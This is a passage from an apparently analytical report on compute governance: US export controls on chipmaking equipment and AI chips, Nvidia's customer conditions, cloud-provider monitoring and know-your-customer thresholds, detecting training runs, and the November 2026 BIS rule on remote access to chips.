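- The US government asks allied countries that make such equipment to adopt matching controls.
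- After 240 days, if an ally hasn't done so, the US applies its own controls to that country's exports. These can cover a foreign machine with any controlled American content at all.

Anyone servicing a machine at a listed factory would then need a licence, which officials would refuse by default. If an ally later adopted matching controls, the US could lift its own. The act would expire after five years.

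The delay gives Chinese factories time to stockpile equipment, buy spare parts and train their own repair staff. The bill originally allowed allies 150 days, according to FDD Action's endorsement of it, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The committee version allows 240, and the government can add up to 60 more, but only if it judges the delay worthwhile despite the risk of Chinese stockpiling.

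The Dutch company ASML has the most to lose. By Faisal's figures, China will provide about a fifth of its revenue in 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML can stop servicing a machine, but the Dutch government decides whether Dutch law requires it to. The bill would let the US override that decision because ASML's machines contain American parts.

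The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026), but it was still not law by 4 December. The Dutch government formally rejected the proposal in November (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to the Chinese state media outlet People's Daily Online (*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner also objected.

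It's hard to say how quickly a servicing ban would hurt Chinese factories, because when only American companies had to withdraw, the factories could turn to Dutch and Japanese suppliers for some of what they needed. The MATCH Act would remove that option.

### Nvidia's 51 per cent condition

A supplier can also set conditions on future orders without a new law. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. Stan (2026) writes in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* that the condition applies only to new contracts. Nvidia's sales staff reportedly passed it on verbally, and the company neither confirmed nor denied it.

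Suppose a provider outside China rents 80 per cent of its chips to Chinese companies and wants to buy more. If Nvidia counts the provider's whole business, the provider can comply by keeping its Chinese customers and roughly quadrupling its other business, or by keeping its other business as it is and dropping about three-quarters of its Chinese business. Either way, Nvidia would influence the use of chips it sold years ago by controlling the supply of new ones. If Nvidia counts only the new chips, the condition doesn't apply to the old ones. It is unclear from the reports which Nvidia counts.

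The condition is difficult for outsiders to check. A regulator can't inspect a verbal instruction, and it has no obvious way to find out whether Nvidia makes exceptions for its largest customers.

After BIS extended its licence requirements to four Southeast Asian countries that November, Nvidia went further and told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers there, according to a Korean press report that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Banks paused loans for related projects, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants began trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

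If those reports are right, the loss of future chips and loans changed what companies did with chips they already owned. But an operator that leaves the business has less reason to care whether Nvidia will supply it again, and it may get the best price for its chips in China, where the controls are meant to stop them from going. A system of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $600,000 on the international market in October and about $2.8 million in China, according to Sputnik's *媒体：英伟达要求数据中心客户减少对华业务* (2026), a Russian state media summary of the Financial Times report.

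### Retaliation and substitutes

The main objection to using these levers is that buyers can retaliate by cutting off something the supplier's country needs, or build substitutes and stop needing the supplier.

In April 2025, China began to require export licences for several rare-earth elements, which manufacturers use in magnets for cars, aircraft and electronics. The US lifted its restrictions on chip-design software that July in exchange for China easing those controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China*, which cites Bloomberg.

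Buyers of rare earths also have to keep reordering. A car factory with two months of magnets in its warehouse can keep running for two months after its supplier refuses to sell more, just as a chip designer can keep working until its licence key expires. The outcome depends partly on whose supply runs out first. Chinese retaliation may have defeated the software halt, or the halt may have given the US something to trade for rare earths. Either way, the US gave up the restriction after about six weeks, before it could do lasting harm to Chinese chip design.

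The evidence of substitution is clearest at Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of the company's data centres, in Inner Mongolia, already has as much computing power as about 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

Cut-offs may also improve Chinese chips indirectly. A developer that can't buy Nvidia's chips has to get Huawei's chips working instead, and the problems it finds help Huawei improve its software. Epoch AI thinks this could make Huawei more competitive than its chips' specifications suggest, though the process has only just begun.

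### How much China can make

Supporters of export controls reply that China would have built substitutes anyway. The Chinese government banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres in 2025, and it held back H200s in 2026 after the US had agreed to sell them. Both decisions strongly suggest that China was not trying to keep buying American chips for as long as possible. However, earlier US controls may be the reason China wanted independence, and nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have grown without those controls.

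The stronger part of the reply is about manufacturing. Epoch AI estimates the total computing power of the chips each company will make in 2026, expressed as a number of H100s:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Equivalent in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's total is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. It roughly equals the computing power China would have received if all the American chips that BIS approved for sale there in the first half of the year had been delivered.

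Even this output depends partly on foreign parts. AI chips work best with high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips to move data faster. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China, and half will use a slower kind of memory.

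If Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supply in 2028 would raise that share to only about 11 per cent. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make less than a fifth as much in 2030 as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

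These comparisons assume that specifications fully capture a chip's performance, so they probably overstate how good Huawei's chips are. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's after failing to complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

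The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses the same shortage to argue against selling to China. It estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Selling chips now to keep China dependent would therefore also give it a stock that makes a later cut-off less harmful.

How good a substitute has to be depends on what the buyer wants. The company with 10,000 chips needs about 900 replacements in the first year to keep its computing power steady, but about 16,900 new chips to keep up with a competitor whose computing power grows 2.6 times a year. China's chip industry can probably supply something like the smaller number, but it is currently far from supplying the larger one.

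Its plans for catching up depend on the machines that the MATCH Act covers. Epoch AI's forecasts rely on an estimate that CXMT will expand its high-bandwidth memory capacity from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. CXMT is one of the five companies that would lose foreign equipment and servicing under the act. An effective servicing ban could therefore slow China's production of substitutes, though it would also give Chinese companies another reason to make their own machines.

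## Cloud access: how a provider sees and cuts off a customer

A company that rents chips leaves them in the provider's building, where the provider can measure how hard they are working and turn them off. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that governments could use this position to oversee the largest AI projects. They propose four roles for providers:

- Securing: protect customers' models and data from theft.
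- Record keeping: keep track of who rents what, and how much they use.
- Verifying: check who customers are and whether they are doing what they have declared.
- Enforcing: restrict or end access when a customer breaks the rules.

Providers already guard their buildings and networks because customers expect it, and they keep records for billing. Checking on customers and cutting them off on a government's behalf would be largely new. Security also matters for enforcement, because a provider can't cut off a thief who has copied a model elsewhere. Heim and colleagues judge that a careful provider and customer can keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

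### What the provider learns at each step

At sign-up, the provider collects a name, a billing address and payment details, and it logs the customer's devices and internet addresses. Customers can fake much of this. A credit card doesn't show who owns a company, so a provider that wants to know has to ask for ownership documents and check them against public registers. The largest customers find it hardest to stay anonymous because, as Egan and Heim point out, anyone who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff, often well in advance.

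Because the provider allocates the chips, it knows their type, their number and the speed of the connections between them. A customer that orders tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network is probably planning a large training run. The provider can't tell from the order what the customer will train, and if the customer rents the chips to someone else, the provider may not know who is using them.

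The provider meters chip use for billing, and customers can hardly falsify the totals. A total can be well above what the customer used to train any one model, because developers also run experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that a whole project may take two to four times as much computing as the final training run. A customer billed for 10²⁶ operations may therefore have used only a quarter to a half of them to train its final model.

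Providers also measure power use and the traffic between machines, and some record how busy each chip's processor and memory are. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and learned that providers often use such data to improve their services. A large training run should stand out in this data because tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to or from the internet.

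A provider that reported a suspected training run to a regulator could name the customer, state how much computing power the customer had used and say that it was probably training a model. The provider couldn't say whether the model was dangerous, because providers don't normally see a customer's code, data or model.

Suspending a customer is technically the easiest step. Providers routinely close accounts and can also stop a single job. It is much harder to stop a particular model wherever it is running. If 500 customers had downloaded the same dangerous model, the provider would not know which accounts to close without looking inside them.

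### Telling training from other work

Older research suggested that a provider could recognise a job from technical measurements alone. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy, using data on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT supercomputer. They warn that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

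In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether training can be distinguished from other computing work, which matters for rules on training. They collected data from 1,396 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. The runs included training, inference (using a finished model) and unrelated work such as video processing and scientific simulation. They took nine measurements every second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, which the chips already provide and which don't reveal the customer's data.

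Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It caught 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work. That still produces many false alarms if training is rare. If a provider checked 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were training, it would catch about 99 and wrongly flag about 300 others, so three out of four flags would be mistakes. A provider that checked only its 50 largest customers would have just one or two false alarms.

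The tests used at most eight chips at a time, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. Rahman and Tajdari found training across several chips easier to detect than training on one, because the chips have to exchange data. Larger runs may therefore be even easier to detect, but confirming this would require tests in a commercial data centre.

The provider controls the software that takes these measurements, so it can trust them when watching a tenant, but a regulator checking the provider can't. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tried a method that avoids the provider's software. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of it running 17 language models and 25 other tasks. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy,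 even for language models it had not been trained on. In their tests, deliberate disguise made some training harder to detect but also slowed it.

Inspectors would need physical access to fit such probes, and would probably have to be on site permanently. A regulator could manage that at a few very large data centres, but hardly at every company that rents out chips.

Distinguishing training from inference may also become less useful for oversight. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that developers increasingly improve results by using more computing power when a model answers, and that a little further training can change a model a great deal. A rule that covers only large training runs would miss both.

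### A threshold for closer checks

Egan and Heim base their know-your-customer (KYC) scheme on the rules for banks. A provider would make only light identity checks on most customers but would count the computing operations each one used. A customer that reached a set number of operations would have to pass a much more thorough check. In 2023 they suggested setting the threshold at about the amount used to train GPT-4, then adjusting it as technology changed.

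The thorough check would cover the company's directors, its senior managers and anyone who owns at least a quarter of it or has substantial control over it. The provider would also ask what the computing was for and report customers that matched a government description of high risk, such as those on the US trade blacklist. It would issue warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold and cut off any customer that reached 100 per cent without passing the check.

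Egan and Heim expect few customers to come near the threshold by accident, because frontier developers use vastly more computing than almost everyone else. But a public threshold gives customers a reason to stay just below it. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some people began splitting their money into smaller deposits, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could split up a training run in the same way.

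### A run split over five providers

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a company wants to train a model with exactly that many. By Heim and Egan's earlier calculation, it needs about 48,000 H100 chips for 60 days. To avoid attention, it rents 9,600 chips from each of five providers and runs them all at once.

| | Operations each provider counts | Share of threshold | Total across all five | Share of threshold |
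|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 10²⁴ | 1% | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Day 30 | 10²⁵ | 10% | 5 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
| Day 48 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 16% | 8 × 10²⁵ | 80% |
| Day 60 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20% | 10²⁶ | 100% |

No provider alone reaches its 50 per cent warning. If the providers pool their figures, the warnings come on days 30 and 48, and the second leaves 12 days to question the customer or stop the run.

To do the pooling, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers report any possible training job above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold. A central body would then add up each customer's jobs. In the example, all five providers would file a report on day 3.

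To stay below the lower level, the company would have to spread its work over more than 100 accounts, each with fewer than 480 chips. Seferis and Fist expect fewer than ten providers to be capable of hosting frontier training, so the company would need, on average, more than ten accounts at each, under names that nobody could connect. Identity checks therefore matter as much as adding up usage, because a regulator can't total one company's usage if its accounts appear to belong to 100 different companies.

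The company could instead rent all 48,000 chips from one provider for 12 days, then take its half-trained model to the next. Each provider would again count 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the total would be the same.

Running all the parts at once is harder to hide because they have to share what they have learned. After every step of ordinary training, each part exchanges roughly as much data as the whole model contains, which is about 2 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each. Researchers have cut this traffic about 500-fold, but their tests used only four groups of eight chips. Seferis and Fist argue that a provider would still notice the regular transfers. They have not tested their method on real traffic, and they accept that it would fail if the parts could train almost independently.

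A fixed threshold also becomes easier to avoid as training methods improve. Seferis and Fist use an estimate that the computing needed to reach the same result falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and its developer could stay under the threshold without splitting the work.

Competition law is another obstacle, since it can restrict what rival companies tell each other about their customers. Egan and Heim recommend that the US government publish guidance on what providers may share. They also suggest cryptographic methods that let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

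### When the law connects provider and regulator

A provider's ability to monitor and cut off customers gives a regulator no power unless the law requires providers to report what they see or obey orders to act. Without such a law, a provider can ignore a suspicious training run or refuse an official's request to close an account.

The United States came close to imposing such duties. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make providers verify and record the identity of foreign customers, mainly to combat hacking. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the department to make providers also report foreign customers that trained highly capable AI models. The department proposed a rule on 29 January 2024 that would have imposed both requirements and let it restrict or prohibit certain foreign accounts.

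The government rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. That March, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal. The separate 2021 order stayed in force, but it would require nothing of providers until the Commerce Department finished a rule.

US sanctions law also forbids providers from serving people and companies on the Treasury's blacklist, and the November 2026 rule on remote access requires licences for certain Chinese customers. Neither creates a general duty to report large training runs. The 2024 proposal would have covered only foreign customers, whereas Heim and colleagues wanted providers to keep similar records on American companies that train the largest models.

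The European Union's AI Act puts the main duty on the developer. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission, which can enforce this from August 2026. The cloud provider has no matching duty to report the run. The company in the example would have to notify the Commission however many providers it used, but if it did not, the Commission would have to find out about the run some other way.

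Even a clear legal duty may achieve little without penalties. Egan and Heim describe how US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, until the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, as did customers' efforts to avoid being reported.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft had said in May that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate.

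On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the storage and AI services it supplied to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The investigators relied on Microsoft's business records, including the amount of storage the ministry used in the Netherlands, and did not look at the customer's data. The records supported parts of the journalists' account.

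Microsoft had held many of these records all along. They showed how much storage the customer was using but not what was in it, and Microsoft acted only after journalists with other sources explained what the storage was for. Better metering would probably not have revealed that purpose any sooner.

Microsoft made the decision 50 days after the report, without a government order. The Guardian reported that the unit had apparently moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the August story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If so, the unit lost some useful services but still had the recordings. The cut-off was also narrow, since Microsoft continued to supply other services to the Israeli military.

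### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Microsoft acted much faster against Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49 per cent owned by Russia's Rosneft. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft cut off the company's email and Teams messaging. Nayara complained that it had also lost access to its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full.

The EU had published Nayara's name, so Microsoft didn't need to detect anything. Nayara operates in India, which had not joined the sanctions, and argued that neither US nor Indian law required Microsoft to suspend service. It sued in the Delhi High Court and moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, about eight days after suspending them and before the court ruled.

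The service was office software, not AI computing, but the control works the same way. The cut-off came within four days of a legal decision, compared with seven weeks when Microsoft had to decide by itself. Nayara could also use the law to fight back. A global provider answers to courts in every country where it does business, so one government's order may not keep a foreign customer disconnected for long.

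### SpaceX's right to take back Anthropic's chips

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, then wrote on X that the company could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. According to Fortune (2026), this condition was not in the press release. It's unclear whether the contract includes it.

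Under the terms the companies have disclosed, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice once a fixed period ends, whether or not any harm has occurred. Anthropic's October share-offering document, which *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares with SpaceX's filings, describes two agreements whose fixed periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceX could therefore take the chips back for any reason from about April 2027.

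SpaceX may be more likely to cut off Anthropic over a shortage of chips than over harm to humanity. SpaceX trains its own AI models, which compete with Anthropic's. Musk wrote that SpaceX had proposed the deal's short term and might need the capacity back if supply became "super tight", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*. He also promised Anthropic a reasonable way out.

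Cancelling would be expensive for SpaceX unless it found another use for the chips quickly. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX told US regulators that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity because such chips were scarce. Anthropic might have more trouble replacing it. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that SpaceX can give notice before much of Anthropic's replacement capacity is due to arrive.

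As a safety measure, the 90-day notice is very slow. Even if Colossus 1's chips were only as fast as H100s, they could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days, or nearly seven such runs before the notice expired. A right to reclaim the chips immediately would remove the delay, but it would let SpaceX, a competitor, decide what counts as harm. A regulator could use such a clause only if it had the power to tell SpaceX when to invoke it.

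### Privacy and purpose

Companies keep medical records, trade secrets and unreleased products on rented computers, and many would leave a provider that searched that data for a government. The KYC scheme avoids most of this problem because it uses identity documents and billing records. It also applies mainly to a few large companies, which data protection law generally protects less than it protects individuals.

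Because of that privacy, providers don't know what their customers are doing. Unit 8200's storage bill would have looked much the same if it had been storing weather data. Inspecting customers' data might have revealed the recordings, but it would also have exposed the data of every other customer the provider inspected.

Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let a customer prove, for example, which kind of data it used for training, without showing the data to the provider. The chips would produce a tamper-resistant record as proof. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building this into AI chips and servers would take two to four years. This method would work only for facts that someone had thought to ask the customer to prove.

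### Companies that own their data centres

Several of the largest AI developers, including Google and Meta, have their own data centres, so no outside provider can count their chip-hours or close their accounts. Egan and Heim suggest treating such a company as its own customer and requiring it to keep the same records on its internal projects. They think this would probably need a new presidential order, because the 2021 order covered only rented computing.

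Records would help a regulator question a company that owns its data centres, but wouldn't let the regulator cut off the company's computing. The company is unlikely to cut itself off, especially in the middle of an expensive training run. The regulator would need inspectors, perhaps with power probes like those of Gargiulo and Kulp, and the legal authority to order the company to stop. If cloud providers face strict duties and owners don't, developers that can afford to build their own data centres will have another reason to do so.

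### European moves to domestic clouds

Smaller customers can respond to a cut-off by changing provider. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that US rules could push customers towards countries with looser ones unless other governments adopted similar rules. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes switching easier by requiring cloud providers to help customers move their data and applications to a competitor.

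Some European institutions have left American suppliers. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the US sanctioned him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. That October, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German alternative. The same month, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes away from Microsoft, although it had decided to do so before the dispute over the prosecutor's email.

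By then, fear of a cut-off had persuaded some public bodies to change their email and office software, but there was little sign that customers in general were leaving American clouds. Synergy Research Group estimated in July 2025 that European companies had about 15 per cent of the European cloud market, down from 29 per cent in 2017 but roughly the same as in 2022. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 70 per cent.

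AI computing is harder to replace than email because it needs large numbers of advanced chips. The French AI company Mistral announced in June 2025 that it would build its own cloud in France, starting with 18,000 chips from Nvidia. An American provider can't cut off a European company's access to that cloud, though the US government can still restrict Mistral's next order of chips.

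## The November 2026 US rule on renting chips remotely

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips abroad that US rules prevented them from buying. Tan cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. A month after that report, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal to rent 15,000 Blackwell chips in Japan. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a commentary on a later Journal investigation, that data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies.

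These rentals were legal because BIS controlled where chips went but not who used them over a network. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Tan points out that BIS could still have restricted remote users through conditions on the chips' export licences, but had not historically done so. Shipments to Indonesia or Japan generally needed no licence, so there was usually no licence to attach conditions to.

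The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its approach on 19 November 2026, when its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The most important part is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24.

### When a supplier needs a licence

Section 744.24 is an end-use control, so the need for a licence depends on how the chips will be used after delivery. The licence is for supplying the chips, and BIS is using its authority over them to influence who rents them. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary from AIAIAI.FYI, is slightly imprecise in describing the rule as treating remote access as an export.

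Suppose an American supplier wants to send 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips to a data centre in Japan. The supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will give a Chinese company a significant volume of computing power. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely, and BIS can infer knowledge when a supplier deliberately avoids finding out. BIS expects suppliers and data centres to investigate their customers, including anyone who indirectly owns or controls those customers.

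A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, so Tencent can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The same test applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. BIS already used this test for chip sales. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that in May BIS confirmed that suppliers needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the subsidiary was. Officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap in that requirement.

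Indirect access also counts, such as when a company in Shanghai rents chips from a reseller in Singapore, which rents them from a Malaysian data centre.

The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows its users. ByteDance could therefore keep renting many chips abroad to recommend videos, but its provider would need a licence if ByteDance used them to train a chatbot. BIS reasons that recommending videos doesn't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption may be hard to enforce, because ByteDance could use the same chips for both purposes and providers don't normally look at their customers' work.

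Most suppliers ship finished servers, which may contain parts from many countries. US export rules often exempt foreign-made goods if only a small share of their value is American, but Morrison Foerster notes that suppliers can't use that exemption here. If a foreign-made server contains a covered American chip, the licence requirement applies to the chip, however small its share of the server's value.

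### How many chips are 12 million TPP?

A volume of computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip, which matches the TPP of Nvidia's H100. At that rate, the threshold is about 760 H100s.

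Fewer of Nvidia's newer chips are needed to reach the threshold. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000, so 333 of them are enough. The slightly faster version in Nvidia's GB200 servers has a TPP of about 40,000, so 300 are enough.

The table compares the threshold with the two Chinese rentals, counting INF Tech's chips as B200s. The last column assumes 40 per cent utilisation, as in Heim and Egan's calculation that 48,000 H100s would need 60 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

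| Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s | 12 million | 1 | 10 years |
| INF Tech's 2,300 | 83 million | 7 | 18 months |
| Tencent's 15,000 | 540 million | 45 | 12 weeks |

Both rentals are far above the threshold, but the threshold is far below what a company needs to train a frontier model. BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and running one can take far fewer chips. The drawback is that a Chinese bank or carmaker with fairly ordinary plans for AI could also exceed the threshold.

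In May 2026, Tan suggested a much higher threshold, under which BIS would examine only clusters large enough to train frontier models. That would exempt companies like INF Tech, which Tan thinks has enough chips to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. It might also exempt Tencent. If BIS set the limit at 48,000 H100s, Tencent's 15,000 B200s would fall below it, although they could finish a training run in 12 weeks that would take the H100s 60 days.

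#### Linked data centres

A provider could try to stay below the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among several buildings. Section 744.24 therefore adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole. For example, if a provider rents 400 H100s to Chinese customers at each of three sites, the chips at each site total about 6.3 million TPP. The provider needs a licence if the sites are linked, because BIS then counts 19 million TPP, but not if each site works independently.

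It's less clear how to count several customers at one site. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". A data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a licence if the threshold applies to each customer separately, but would be at nine times the limit if it applies to all of them together. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how to add up computing power to be among the main issues for companies to raise with BIS, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

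A Chinese company could also rent from unconnected providers. To match 48,000 H100s, it would need more than 60 unlinked data centres, each just below the threshold. Coordinating a training run across that many sites would be very hard. Running a finished model would be easier to divide up, because different data centres can handle different users' questions without exchanging much data.

### A change of customer after delivery

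Section 744.24 also applies to chips that have already been delivered. Suppose the Japanese data centre buys its 1,000 B200s in January to serve a Japanese carmaker. Nobody needs a licence for this. In June the carmaker leaves, and the data centre wants to rent 500 of the chips to a company in Shanghai. Those 500 chips have a TPP of 18 million, so the data centre now needs permission from BIS, even though the chips haven't moved.

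US export law makes this possible because it defines a transfer within a foreign country broadly, to include any change in who uses an item or how they use it. Whoever makes the change must get the licence, usually the data centre's owner or operator. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if that company took no part in the original export. A company that buys the chips second-hand would need a licence too.

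The rule gives chip sales, otherwise a one-time lever, continuing legal force. Before, a data centre in Japan could buy chips freely and choose its own customers. Now, for as long as it has the chips, it needs US permission to take on a large Chinese customer.

If the data centre rents chips to the Shanghai company without a licence, BIS can fine the data centre or add it to the Entity List. But BIS still can't cut off the company's access directly, so the company can keep using the chips until the data centre disconnects it.

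### Ninety days for existing customers

The rule is more lenient towards data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold, giving them until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions".

This penalty mainly deters providers that plan to buy more chips. For example, a provider in Malaysia might have 10,000 Nvidia chips and rent 4,000 of them to a Chinese company. If it plans to buy another 10,000 next year, losing access to them would probably cost it more than losing the tenant, especially while AI chips are scarce and it can find another tenant quickly. A provider with no plans to grow has much less to lose, and could keep renting to the Chinese company until the chips wear out.

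Existing contracts make the choice harder. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's computing capacity for five to seven years. A provider that cuts off a tenant in the first year may owe compensation, unless the contract allows termination when the law changes.

Ninety days is also long enough for a large tenant to finish important work. If Tencent's 15,000 chips were running when the rule took effect, the company could have started a training run of 10²⁶ operations on them that day and finished about a week before the deadline. It could then have downloaded the weights and run the model elsewhere.

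Providers may not have to cut anyone off. BIS will review licence applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that it applies to many chip sales. By early December there was no public sign of how many it would grant or what conditions it would attach.

### Five countries and an exception for American companies

Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser.

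Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need a licence for the five countries, provided that their suppliers report the shipments. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), these reports are monthly. An American company can keep building in Malaysia without waiting for BIS to grant a licence, which gives it an advantage over Malaysian competitors. The exception doesn't cover section 744.24, so the company still needs a licence to rent a large number of those chips to Chinese customers.

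| Owner and location of data centre | Does it rent 500 B200s to a Chinese company? | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese owner, Japan | No | No |
| Japanese owner, Japan | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian owner, Malaysia | No | Yes |
| US owner, Malaysia | No | No, but the supplier must report |
| US owner, Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| US owner, Texas | Yes | No |

BIS gave suppliers until 21 December 2026 to finish shipments that were already on their way and met certain conditions, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

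#### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published in January 2025 and never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and given most countries a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. The November rule sets no national quotas, so a country can import any number of chips if its companies obtain the licences they need. BIS also removed the Diffusion Rule's export control on model weights.

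#### Chips that Chinese companies design themselves

A Chinese company that can't buy or rent Nvidia's chips could design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them. To prevent this, US rules already required factories to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted data-centre chips unless the factory or designer could show otherwise. The November rule reduces the ways they can show this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Without this change, tighter limits on renting would have given Chinese companies another reason to use foreign factories.

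### Why a rental in Texas needs no licence

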